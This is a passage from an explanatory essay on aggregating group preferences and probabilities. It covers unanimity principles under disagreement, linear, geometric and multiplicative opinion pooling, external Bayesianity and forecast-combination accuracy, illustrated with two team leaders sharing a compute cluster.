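Mongin suggests that people who defend unanimity often have a different principle in mind, a welfare principle that the group should choose an option if it makes everyone better off. But R doesn't make everyone better off than K. If the chips are on time, Ben's team gets nothing, and if they are late, Ana's team gets nothing.

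That still leaves the complaint that both leaders would reject K. Mongin's distinction between preferring and deciding suggests an answer. Under the principle of democratic sovereignty, a decision is legitimate because the people made it. Voters may, for tactical reasons, unanimously elect a president whom some of them like least, and the result still stands. A drafter could therefore have the system rank K above R by default, but follow R if Ana and Ben jointly instruct it to. Before giving that instruction, each would learn that the other also expects to win and wants R for that reason, which might make them reconsider. If they still wanted R, the decision would be their own rather than one the system inferred from two private sets of numbers. This seems the best answer to the objection for two team leaders, but thousands of users can't meet to give a joint instruction.

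Mongin extends his argument further than many people will accept. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists want the second and dislike the first, and both groups support the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks the group need not respect this agreement either. But many ordinary compromises have the same structure. Ana might accept a schedule because she likes its mornings, and Ben because he likes its evenings, without either making a mistake. The argument is more convincing for probabilities, since two conflicting estimates of the same chance can't both be right.

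### Counting agreement only where probabilities coincide

Gilboa and colleagues propose counting unanimous preferences only between options for which everyone assigns the same probability to each outcome. A bet on a fair coin qualifies, and so does a bet on the chips if everyone agrees on the probabilities. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that, if the members and the group all maximise expected utility in Savage's sense, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

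The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, since the condition covers all lotteries with agreed chances. The result for probabilities is more surprising, because the condition applies only to events on which people agree. The proof begins with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen, so the group must be indifferent too, and it must therefore also consider the event 50% likely.

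Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance, and Ben a 20% chance, both to the chips being on time and to the new cooling plant passing its inspection. A player tosses a fair coin. On heads, the player wins if the chips are on time, and on tails, the player wins if the plant fails its inspection. Ana's chance of a win is half of 80% plus half of 20%, and Ben's is half of 20% plus half of 80%. Both figures are 50%, so the group's must be too, which is possible only if the group gives the same probability to the chips being on time and the plant passing. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Other bets of this kind show that it must be a weighted sum of them.

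The weights are the same for every event. Even if Ana knows the supplier well and knows nothing about cooling, the group has to give her opinion the same weight on both. Ruling out negative weights takes a slightly stronger condition, as it does in Harsanyi's theorem. The next section discusses the merits of such averages.

Rule R isn't an option with agreed chances, because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely each team is to get the time. The group therefore doesn't have to follow their shared preference for R. With equal value weights, the group gives R an average utility of 5 and K an average of 6 whatever probabilities it uses, so it chooses K. In the duel, equal weights give an average utility of −2 whoever wins, compared with 0 for no duel. A group that averages probabilities and utilities can favour the duel only if one man has more than 97.6% of the value weight.

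Gilboa and colleagues also welcome this result for a political reason. If no ranking could represent everybody, a party that won power by a small majority might feel excused from considering the minority. They think the earlier impossibility theorems don't excuse such a party, because those theorems rely on agreements like the one between the duellists.

### One probability that everyone could share

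Respecting only unanimous preferences based on identical probabilities would exclude some that seem perfectly sound. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at 30% but is willing to invest the $1 million for half the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if they agreed on any probability from 30% to 90%.

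Under the no-betting criterion, an agreement to replace option g with option f counts if it meets two conditions. Everyone affected by the change must prefer f by their own probabilities, and there must be at least one probability distribution that would lead them all to prefer f if they shared it, even if none of them actually holds it. Replacing K with rule R fails the second condition because Ana would prefer R only if the probability of punctual chips were above 60%, and Ben only if it were below 40%, so no shared probability would lead both to prefer R. If the compromise K were worth only 4.9 to each leader, R would pass, since both would prefer it at any shared probability between 49% and 51%.

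The criterion has an equivalent form that doesn't mention probabilities. A shared distribution exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, f has a higher weighted total than g in at least one state. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains in that state from the change from g to f. A shared probability at which everyone expects to gain is a way of picking states at random that guarantees the first player a positive average. By the minimax theorem, such a way exists exactly when, for every random choice of persons, some state gives the first player a positive average. In the cluster, the change from K to R gives one leader 4 and takes 6 from the other. If the second player picks Ana or Ben with equal chances, the first player averages −1 in both states, so there is no shared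 probability at which both leaders expect to gain.

Gilboa and colleagues show that pure bets never pass the test. They also prove that, when people care only about their own money and don't seek risk, an agreement that fails the test reveals a disagreement that an outsider could exploit. If the outsider knew people's utilities and that they had accepted the change, he or she could design a bet that at least two of them would take even if they started with no risk, and charge a fee for it. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank that want to trade to name a single probability at which both would gain. An AI system could ask Ana and Ben the same question before carrying out a joint request.

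The drafter can look for a shared probability judgment without knowing anyone's actual probabilities, so a bet can pass the test because of a state that nobody believes in. Suppose the drafter lists a third state, in which a donor gives the laboratory a second cluster. In that state, R would give each team all the time it wants, worth 10 to each, while K would still be worth 6. Ana and Ben both consider the gift impossible, but R now passes the test because both leaders would prefer it if they gave the gift a 30% chance and divided the rest equally between punctual and late chips.

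Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still allow every distribution, because when people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and they may all be wrong even where they agree. Qu proposes a stricter rule: the shared distribution must match the members' probabilities for every event on which they agree. In his example, Alice and Bob each give a 10% chance that a pillow is a valuable limited edition filled with goose down. They disagree about what it is filled with otherwise, and plan to cut it open to settle a bet. If it is the limited edition, they will sell it and share the profit. Each expects to gain $1. The bet is acceptable under the no-betting criterion, but only because both would gain if they thought the chance of goose down was more than 60%. Qu's rule excludes probabilities that high, so the bet fails. His rule would also exclude the donor's gift, but it requires the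 drafter to know people's probabilities.

Neither criterion gives the group a complete ranking, and an expected-utility ranking can't respect all the agreements that meet the criteria. Each bet in the proof of the dictator theorem affects only one leader, whose own probability can serve as the shared one, so that leader's preferences about the bet meet both criteria. To respect all these preferences, the group would again have to put the chance of punctual chips at both 80% and 20%. A drafter can use the criteria to screen proposals that the stakeholders make together, but not to build the group's ranking.

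### Agreement at every probability in the group's range

Brunnermeier and colleagues use a simpler example, a bet about what a pillow is filled with. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100, and they will split the $50 cost of replacing the pillow after cutting it open. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

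In 2014, Brunnermeier and colleagues published a belief-neutral criterion, which doesn't require deciding who is right. A planner using it evaluates outcomes under every weighted average of the members' probabilities and draws a conclusion only if it holds under all of them. *Robust Social Planning* credits them with pioneering the study of planners who suspect that people's beliefs are distorted.

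The criterion has versions with and without value weights. With equal weights, K averages 6 and R averages 5 at every probability from 20% to 80%, so the group should choose K. If Ana's weight were three times Ben's, K's weighted average would still be 6, but R's would be 3.5 at a probability of 20% and 6.5 at 80%, so the criterion would not rank the two rules.

Under the version without weights, a choice is inefficient if, at every average of the members' probabilities, everyone would prefer some alternative, which may differ from one probability to another. If both leaders put the chance of punctual chips at 50%, each would expect 5 from R and prefer the split. If they both put it at 80%, R would be worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Both would then prefer a draw with a 60% chance of giving Ana's team all the time and a 40% chance of splitting it, which is worth 8.4 to her and 2.4 to him. Similar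 draws beat R at every other probability in the range, so R is inefficient whoever is right about the supplier. No alternative to K would be better for both leaders at any shared probability.

The version with weights is compatible with expected utility, unlike the no-betting criterion. If a group uses the same value weights and any average of its members' probabilities, that average is among the probabilities the criterion checks, so the group's ranking can't contradict any verdict the criterion gives.

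Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, connect this idea with averaging. Under their belief-proof principle, the group must respect a unanimous preference only if every member would hold it at every probability that society can consider reasonable. They prove that a group satisfies this principle exactly when its utility and probability are weighted averages of the members' utilities and probabilities, respectively. If any probability from 20% to 80% is reasonable, the principle doesn't require R, because Ben would prefer K at 80% and Ana would prefer it at 20%. The group can then choose K by averaging, as it can under the principle that counts only shared probabilities.

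### When people agree on a probability but have different evidence

Averaging, and the principles that lead to it, assume that agreement about probabilities deserves respect. Mongin gives a simple counterexample. An urn holds black and white balls, say 10% of them white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%, the chance that the other ball was also black, and someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%. If both say 10%, any average of their answers is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

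This also undermines Mongin's attempted repair. He considers a principle that counts unanimous preferences only if people agree about both the relevant probabilities and values, and notes that it avoids the impossibility theorem. But if everyone prefers a win to a loss and thinks an event is more likely than not, everyone prefers betting on it to betting against it, and for the same reasons. The principle then requires the group to have the same preference. If the group maximises expected utility, it must therefore accept the shared opinion, even in the urn case.

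Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, raise the same objection to counting agreement wherever probabilities coincide, using the name complementary ignorance from Mongin and Pivato's work. In a version with the cluster, suppose that one of seven ships, all equally likely, is carrying the chips, and that only ship 7 will be late. Ana learns that the chips are on ship 1, 2, 3 or 7, and Ben that they are on ship 4, 5, 6 or 7. Each now thinks there is a 75% chance that the chips will be on time. Both would therefore prefer a plan that gives them the split if the chips are on time and gives nobody any cluster time if they are late over a plan that does the reverse.

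Ana and Ben agree on the probability, the values and the option. But their combined evidence shows that the chips are on ship 7, so the option they both prefer is certain to leave the cluster unused. The shared-probability principle, the no-betting criterion and the belief-neutral criterion would all endorse that option. As Pivato and Tchouante point out, anyone with a full list of the two leaders' probabilities could see the problem, because Ana rules out ships 4 to 6 and Ben rules out ships 1 to 3. A drafter who asks only for the chance that the chips are on time will miss it.

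Sharing evidence before stating probabilities, as the previous section recommends, prevents this mistake. Exchanging only the probabilities may be enough in simple cases. If the two people at the urn hear each other's answers, each realises that the other drew a white ball, and both move to 100%. But Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of such exchanges, there is a more complicated case in which people still agree on a misleading figure.

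### Fixing the values and leaving the probabilities open

Pivato and Tchouante respond by treating how much each person's values should count as an ethical question and the group's probability as a question about evidence. They see no reason why one theorem should answer both, and they report two earlier proposals that separate the questions. In 2020, Mongin and Pivato assumed that the states come from two sources, one objective, such as a lottery machine, and one subjective. If the group respects unanimity only about the objective source, its utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but it can hold any opinion about the subjective source. In 2022, Pivato replaced the lottery machine with an endless stream of information and required the group to respect only unanimous preferences that would persist as people learned more. The group's utility is again a weighted sum, and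 people's beliefs need only overlap in a weak sense.

Pivato and Tchouante need neither a lottery machine nor a stream of information, because they use an idea that Henri Poincaré introduced to explain roulette. Suppose the chips can arrive at any moment in a period whose midpoint is the deadline. Ana gives the first half an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%, and neither favours any moment within a half over another. If the arrival time is written as a decimal fraction of the period, Ana thinks the first digit has a 56% chance of being even, and Ben thinks 44%. For the second digit, both say 50%. If their opinions varied more smoothly, the gap might never close completely, but it would shrink towards zero with each further digit. People who disagree sharply about when the chips will arrive can therefore agree almost exactly on the probability that a late digit of the arrival time is even.

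Their condition is that if everyone clearly prefers one sequence of bets on such digits to another as the digits get later, the group must not have the opposite preference. Each person's expected utility for these bets approaches that of a lottery with known chances, so Harsanyi's argument applies. They prove that if there are two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, the condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't constrain the group's probability, because bets on late digits carry no information about what anyone believes. It excludes people who are certain of the exact arrival time, since their opinions about the digits would never converge.

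New information doesn't cause problems for the condition either. Ana and Ben could learn different facts about the shipment and still agree about the late digits, so complementary ignorance can't create false agreements.

If the drafter also wants the group's probability to be an average of the members' probabilities, Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for people who maximise expected utility. It applies to options with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. This condition is dangerous, however, because Ana and Ben's choice in the seven ships example was between options of exactly this kind. A drafter can adopt either condition without the other.

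With equal value weights, the group can choose K over R without settling on any probability. For most decisions, though, the drafter still has to find one. Mongin makes a similar complaint about economists who apply unanimity only to outcomes, after the uncertainty is resolved, and don't specify the planner's probability. He also reports the objection that outcomes are never really final. For example, Ana values "all to Ana's team" at 10 partly because she expects the experiments to succeed, and Ben may doubt that they will. A drafter can describe outcomes in more detail, but some disagreement about probabilities will probably remain inside the utilities.

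| Principle | What counts | R against K, with equal value weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unanimity | Any preference that everyone shares | Requires R | Gives an expected-utility ranking a dictator, or rules it out |
| Shared probabilities | Agreement between options whose chances everyone accepts | Does not require R; averaging gives K | Fixes the same probability weights for every event; conflicting private evidence can mislead it |
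| No-betting | Agreement that one shared probability could support | Does not require R or K | Gives no complete ranking; adding a state nobody believes in can let a bet through |
| Belief-consistent | As above, if the shared probability also matches every probability on which people agree | Does not require R or K | Gives no complete ranking; the drafter must know people's probabilities |
| Belief-neutral | Verdicts that hold at every average of the members' probabilities | Favours K | Leaves many pairs unranked; conflicting private evidence can mislead it |
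| Belief-proof | Agreement at probabilities that society can consider reasonable | Does not require R; averaging gives K | Somebody must decide what is reasonable; the group must average |
| Bets on late digits | Agreement about events on which all opinions converge | Does not require R; value weights alone give K | Leaves the group's probability for somebody else to choose |

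## Combining different probabilities into one

If Ana's value weight is three times Ben's, the group needs a probability to choose between rule K and rule R. Rule K has a weighted average of 6, and rule R has one of 2.5 + 5q, where q is the group's probability that the chips arrive on time. R therefore ranks higher only if q is above 70%. Somebody has to combine the two leaders' probabilities into q, which statisticians call opinion pooling.

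If the two probabilities are 80% and 20%, the usual formulas with equal weights all give 50%, because the probabilities are equally far above and below 50%. The formulas give different results if Ana puts the chance at 90% and Ben puts it at 50%.

### Three formulas

Linear pooling averages the members' probabilities for each event A:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

These weights apply to opinions and are separate from the value weights. They are non-negative and add up to 1. Equal weights give a group probability of 70%, which leaves the group indifferent between R and K.

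Geometric pooling works on states. It raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them by a constant c so that they add up to 1:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ.

With two states, this is easier to calculate using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Ana's odds on punctual chips are 9 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 1. With equal weights, the group's odds are the square root of the product of these odds, which is 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. At 75%, the group prefers R.

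Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without taking a root:

P(s) = c × P₀(s) × P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s).

P₀ corrects for what the members knew in common beforehand. If they had no initial reason to favour either state, P₀ drops out and the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares these and other formulas for reports of 30% and 80%. Linear pooling gives 55%, geometric 57% and multiplicative 63%. All three are above one half, so a test that counts only correct yes-or-no predictions can't distinguish the formulas. A choice that depends on a 70% threshold, like the one between R and K, can distinguish them.

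### Averaging event by event

János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and Kevin McConway (1981) found that only linear pooling meets the following two conditions when there are at least three states. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all members agree on every probability, the group must adopt those probabilities.

The proof rests on the fact that probabilities add. Suppose the chips can be early, on schedule or late. Ana and Ben give "early" 30% and 10%, and "on schedule" 20% and 40%, so both give 50% to "early or on schedule". If D is the function that turns the members' probabilities for an event into the group's, then

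D(0.3, 0.1) + D(0.2, 0.4) = D(0.5, 0.5),

and the same must hold for all other such figures. The only functions that add up in this way and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. The unanimity condition makes the weights total 1. It also makes D the same for every event, since adding an event that everybody considers impossible can't change the group's figure.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe the practical advantage that the group's probability for an event doesn't depend on which other events are listed. McConway proved this property equivalent to the first condition. Geometric pooling lacks it. Suppose Ana and Ben both give the chips a 50% chance of being on time. Ana thinks a short delay has a 40% chance and a long one 10%, while Ben reverses these figures. If the drafter lists only "on time" and "late", geometric pooling gives 50%. If the drafter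 splits "late" into short and long delays, the pooled chance that the chips are on time rises to 56%, although neither leader has changed their mind. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, show the same effect with light and heavy rain.

Dietrich replies that linear pooling has this problem in practice too, because people who start thinking about different kinds of delay tend to revise their own probabilities. That is probably true, but it is a poor defence of a formula whose result changes even when people keep their probabilities the same.

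Linear pooling has its own defect, which is that it can link events that every stakeholder considers independent. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that Ana gives an 80% chance and Ben a 20% chance both to the chips arriving on time and to the new cooling plant passing its inspection. Both leaders consider the events independent, so Ana puts the chance of both happening at 64% and Ben puts it at 4%. The averages are 50% for each event and 34% for both together, but independence would require 25%. If the plant passes, a system using these averages will therefore raise its probability that the chips arrive on time from 50% to 68%, although neither leader thinks the events are connected.

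The discrepancy equals the two weights multiplied together, times the leaders' difference about the chips, times their difference about the plant. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It disappears only if one leader has all the weight or if they agree about at least one of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to work from 1977 and 1983. The 68% can be reasonable. If Ana is the more optimistic of the two, the plant's passing is some evidence that optimism is justified this year. But if she knows the supplier well and is only guessing about cooling, the plant's success is no evidence about her judgment of the chips.

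In this example, geometric pooling gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance, which preserves the independence. Dietrich and List point out that geometric pooling doesn't preserve independence in every case, and neither does any other formula considered here, unless one person has all the weight. They also doubt that a group should preserve an independence that is only a coincidence of the numbers. When an independence reflects how the world works, a drafter can pool the opinions about the chips and the opinions about the plant separately, then multiply the two results.

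### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose the supplier's tracking page shows that the chips have left the factory. Both leaders consider this four times as likely if the chips will be on time as if they will be late. The system could pool Ana's and Ben's old opinions and then update the result by Bayes' rule, or it could let them each update first and then pool their new opinions. In 1964 Albert Madansky proposed that the order shouldn't matter, a condition known as external Bayesianity.

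Bayes' rule multiplies everybody's odds by 4. Ana's odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, or 97.3%, and Ben's probability rises from 50% to 80%. Averaging these updated probabilities gives 88.6%, but updating the original average of 70% gives odds of 28:3, or 90.3%. Geometric pooling gives odds of 12:1 whether we pool before or after updating.

| Formula, with equal weights | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
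|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.903 | 0.886 |
| Geometric | 0.75 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Multiplicative, no correction | 0.90 | 0.973 | 0.993 |

Geometric pooling passes because its weights add up to 1. The evidence multiplies every member's probability for state s by the same factor L(s), before rescaling. The formula raises each member's factor to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, which gives L(s) again. Multiplicative pooling fails because it counts the tracking page once for each reader. Madansky proved that linear pooling passes only if one person has all the weight, everyone found the evidence equally likely beforehand, or everyone agrees about the event once they have the evidence.

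A group that fails the test gives power to whoever controls the timing of information. Dietrich and List cite examples from Raiffa in which people withhold evidence until it has the effect they want. The group can also lose money. Before the tracking page changes, a group that averages would pay 90.3 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the chips are on time and is called off if the page shows no dispatch. Once the page shows the dispatch, the same group would sell that bet for 88.6 cents. It loses 1.7 cents whenever the chips are dispatched, and an outsider could make the loss certain by adding a small side bet on the dispatch.

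Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless doubt that a group should want external Bayesianity. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert but disagree about whether a horse won yesterday's race. They then learn that it did, as Daniel had expected. Daniel now has the better record, so he arguably deserves more weight than before, but external Bayesianity with fixed weights doesn't allow his weight to change.

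By Raiffa's formula, for a linear pool to follow Bayes' rule, each person's weight must be multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence, and the weights then rescaled to add up to 1. If the page shows a dispatch 80% of the time when chips will be on time and 20% of the time when they won't, Ana gave the dispatch a 74% chance and Ben gave it 50%. Ana's weight then rises from 50% to about 60%, and the weighted average of the updated opinions is 90.3%, the same result as updating the old average.

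Averaging makes sense if the weights are the group's probabilities that each person has the right model of the supplier. Tammet and colleagues justify averaging in the same way, saying it is correct when one of several alternative cases holds and each report is the probability in one of them. A system that averages once, at the start, and then updates the average is therefore consistent. The inconsistency comes from asking Ana and Ben again after the news and averaging their new answers with the old weights.

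### Evidence that only one person has

The argument for external Bayesianity assumes that everyone receives the same evidence. Dietrich and List argue that external Bayesianity and unanimity both lose their justification when people's evidence is private. If several climate experts start from a low probability and each reaches 90% through separate evidence, their combined evidence supports a probability above 90%.

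For such cases they propose a different condition, that the result should be the same whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Only multiplicative pooling meets this condition. To see why, suppose all members start by giving every state the same probability, and let P₀ be the group's distribution at that point. Ana would move from there to her actual opinion P₁ if she learned evidence that favoured each state s in proportion to P₁(s). The condition then requires the group to multiply its own probabilities by P₁(s), then by P₂(s) for Ben, and so on through the members.

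The correction P₀ prevents the group from counting shared knowledge more than once. Suppose both leaders know that this supplier delivers on time only 20% of the time. Each then receives a separate favourable report, which is four times as likely if the chips will be on time as if they will be late, and moves from 20% to 50%. Linear and geometric pooling both give 50%. But the two reports together multiply the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Multiplying the leaders' current odds without a correction also gives 50%, because it counts the supplier's poor record twice. Dividing that product by the starting odds gives the correct 80%. With n members who share a starting distribution p, P₀(s) must be proportional to 1/p(s)ⁿ⁻¹.

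Real groups usually fall between these extremes, sharing some evidence but not all. Dietrich and List mention a fully Bayesian solution, which treats the members' opinions as data to update on. This requires a probability model covering every combination of opinions in every state. They see no obvious source for such a model and no way for a group to agree on one.

Geometric pooling can sometimes match the fully Bayesian solution with much less information. In the previous section's example of seven ships, averaging gives a 75% chance that the chips will be on time. Geometric pooling over the seven ships correctly gives ship 7, the late one, a probability of 100%, because each of the other ships has a probability of zero according to one of the leaders. *Support for geometric pooling*, by Baccelli and Stewart, gives conditions under which the two methods match in this way, but calls them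 restrictive. One condition is that everybody started from the same probabilities. The drafter also has to ask the leaders about the individual ships, because geometrically pooling their answers to "on time or late?" gives 75% again.

### What a fully Bayesian group must do

Dietrich's theorem covers values as well as probabilities. He considers rules that combine members' expected-utility preferences into an expected-utility ranking for the group, and he imposes three conditions. First, when everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new ranking must be its old one updated by Bayes' rule. Second, if all members assign the same probabilities to everything and are all indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. Third, the group's ranking must change continuously with its members' preferences.

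He proves that a rule meets these conditions if and only if it adds utilities linearly and pools probabilities geometrically. A person's utilities and probabilities can have different weights, so the rule could give Ana more weight on what to aim for and Ben more weight on what will happen.

To show what goes wrong otherwise, Dietrich changes the story of the duel. The first man now thinks there is an 85% chance that he is stronger, a 5% chance that the second man is stronger, and a 10% chance that the second man has a better weapon. The second man gives these states 15%, 15% and 70%. The first man still values losing at −5, but the second values it at 0 because he doesn't mind dying. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Linear pooling gives the states probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, so the duel has an expected utility of −0.75,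 and the group prefers no duel.

Everyone then learns that there is no better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group's probabilities for the two remaining possibilities should become 83% and 17%, which would make the duel worth about 0.08, slightly better than no duel. But averaging the men's updated probabilities gives 72% and 28%, which makes the duel worth −0.19, so the group abandons its plan to duel if this news came. With geometric pooling, the duel is worth −0.74 before the news and 0.01 after it, exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

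The part of the proof about probabilities mirrors the proof for linear pooling, with ratios in place of sums. Suppose everyone learns that the chips are either early or late. Each member's new probabilities depend only on the ratio that member gave to "early" and "late". Bayes' rule leaves the group's ratio unchanged, so the group's original ratio must also depend only on the members' ratios. The ratio of early to on-schedule times the ratio of on-schedule to late equals the ratio of early to late, so the function F that turns the members' ratios into the group's must satisfy F(xy) = F(x)F(y). Continuity then implies that F is a product of powers of the members' ratios, and the unanimity condition makes the powers add up to 1.

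The part about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. If everybody became certain of the same state, they would all have the same probabilities, and the group's utility would have to be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Learning the state changes nobody's utilities, including the group's, so the group's utility must also be that weighted sum beforehand.

The theorem doesn't hold with exactly two states. Learning which of the two is actual leaves nothing uncertain, so linear pooling passes too. The cluster has two states if it is described only by whether the chips are on time, but more once the states also include anything else the system might learn, such as what the tracking page will show.

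Dietrich's unanimity condition is also weaker than Gilboa and colleagues' shared-probability principle, which leads to linear averages. Dietrich conjectures that no rule can satisfy both sets of conditions unless it uses only one person's probabilities.

### Can ethical principles settle a factual question?

Pivato and Tchouante criticize both Dietrich and Gilboa and colleagues for settling values and probabilities with a single theorem. They argue that a good welfare function and a good estimate have to meet different criteria, and that different situations call for different pooling formulas. Metschl similarly argues that a planner should respect people's values, but that it is less clear whether the planner owes the same respect to their beliefs about facts.

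The example of the supplier with a poor record supports them. Both leaders said 50%, but the right answer given their combined evidence was 80%. Any formula that preserves unanimous probabilities returns 50%. Whether 50% or 80% is right depends on how Ana and Ben formed their opinions, which a principle about respecting people does not take into account.

Dietrich has a partial answer. Updating by Bayes' rule is a requirement of consistency rather than ethics, and he proves the result about probabilities separately, without mentioning utilities. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A geometric pool that gives all the weight to the group's worst forecaster satisfies all his conditions.

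The case for ethical principles is stronger where accuracy isn't the aim. Dietrich and List distinguish pooling that tries to reflect the evidence from pooling that tries to represent the members' opinions fairly, and they think linear pooling can be justified only as fair representation. When no evidence will settle a question, fair representation may be the most a group can achieve. But the chips will either arrive on time or not, so for that question it seems better to choose the formula that predicts best.

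### Which formula predicts best

Forecasting tournaments usually rank forecasts by their Brier score, the squared penalty from the quadratic scoring rule described earlier, so lower scores are better.

A linear pool's Brier score can never be worse than the average of the forecasters' scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that this is because squaring penalises large errors disproportionately. If the chips are on time, Ana's 90% scores 0.01 and Ben's 50% scores 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the pooled 70% scores 0.09. If they are late, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben 0.25, an average of 0.53, while the pool scores 0.49. Geometric pooling has no such guarantee. It gives 75%, which scores 0.56 if the chips are late, worse than the leaders' average of 0.53.

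However, *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* reports a 2010 result by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting that averages of probabilities are underconfident, and notes that moving them away from the middle has improved accuracy considerably. When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, each stays closer to the middle than someone with all the evidence would, and so does their average.

The usual remedy, called extremizing, averages the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) and multiplies the result by a number γ greater than 1. As Tammet and colleagues note, with two forecasters γ = 1 is geometric pooling and γ = 2 is multiplicative pooling, so values in between suit people whose evidence partly overlaps. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. Extremized averages of log-odds had the best Brier scores, and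 plain averages of log-odds beat both the mean and the median of the probabilities.

The difference in accuracy between methods can be small. On 856 questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, weighted averages of log-odds had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the weighted median and 0.122 for the weighted average of probabilities. On the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the figures were 0.370, 0.380 and 0.391. Lower is better for both scores as reported here.

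In the newest large comparison, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker language models could together forecast as well as a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 model configurations from ForecastBench, a running test that collects questions about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They formed 16 groups of forecasters, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered, and fitted the weights on separate training questions. With linear pooling, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups and came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. Adding more models did not consistently help.

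With 1,121 pairs, about 70 to a group, luck may have helped the best pair in each group a little. The study is also better evidence for fitting weights than for choosing one formula over another. Peng and colleagues found that fitting the weights mattered. They also report a 2026 comparison by Igor Douven of forecasts from 15 language models, in which methods that learned how to combine forecasts beat both the individual models and the classic formulas. It is uncertain whether any of this applies to a few people who disagree about a supplier.

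For the cluster, the human evidence favours averaging log-odds, with some extremizing if the leaders haven't shared their evidence. Averaging log-odds also limits the harm from a person who has no opinion and writes 50%. If four people say 95% and a fifth says 50%, the average probability is 86%, while the average of the log-odds corresponds to 91%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* makes this point about failed runs of a forecasting program, which default to 50%.

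Extreme answers move the geometric pool much more than the linear pool. If Ben replaces an honest 20% with 0.1% while Ana stays at 80%, the linear pool falls from 50% to 40%, but the geometric pool falls from 50% to 6%. If he says zero, the geometric pool is zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A drafter who uses geometric pooling with people who have a stake in the answer should probably refuse figures below 5% or above 95%. This breaks the exact agreement with Bayes' rule near the limits, but that is a small drawback compared with letting one person force the pool to 0% or 100%.

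### Setting the weights on opinions

Equal weights are the obvious default because they are easy to defend as fair and don't require anyone to judge anyone else's competence. They work badly when some people know more than others or when opinions aren't independent. If four members of Ana's team repeat her 90% because she told them, an equal average of their four opinions with Ana's and Ben's is 83% instead of 70%, even though the group has no new information. When people rely on the same source, it would be better to assign weights to independent sources of information than to individual people. Peng and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2026 that the strongest language models often make such similar forecasts that adding a weaker but different model helps more than adding another strong one.

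Weights based on track record reward accuracy, but they need a long record. Suppose an event of a certain kind happens 80% of the time, and Ana always says 80% while Ben always says 70%. Ana's expected Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.17. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08, so it takes about 250 questions before Ana's expected lead is twice its standard error. The model forecasters in Peng and colleagues' groups had answered more than 1,000 questions each, but Ana and Ben may have seen only a dozen deliveries. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes how its author won a World Cup prediction tournament in 2010 with rough estimates, then did much worse once others started to use data on past results.

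Raiffa's formula adjusts the weights after every event, which can soon give one person nearly all the weight. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, Ana gives each of ten unrelated events a 90% chance, Ben gives each 50%, and nine of the ten happen, Ana ends up with 97.5% of the weight. This is correct if exactly one of them has the right model of all such events, but too harsh if both are partly right or if Ana's success came from an easy run of questions. This adjustment also conflicts with Dietrich's theorem, under which the weights on probabilities may change when people's values change but not when their beliefs do.

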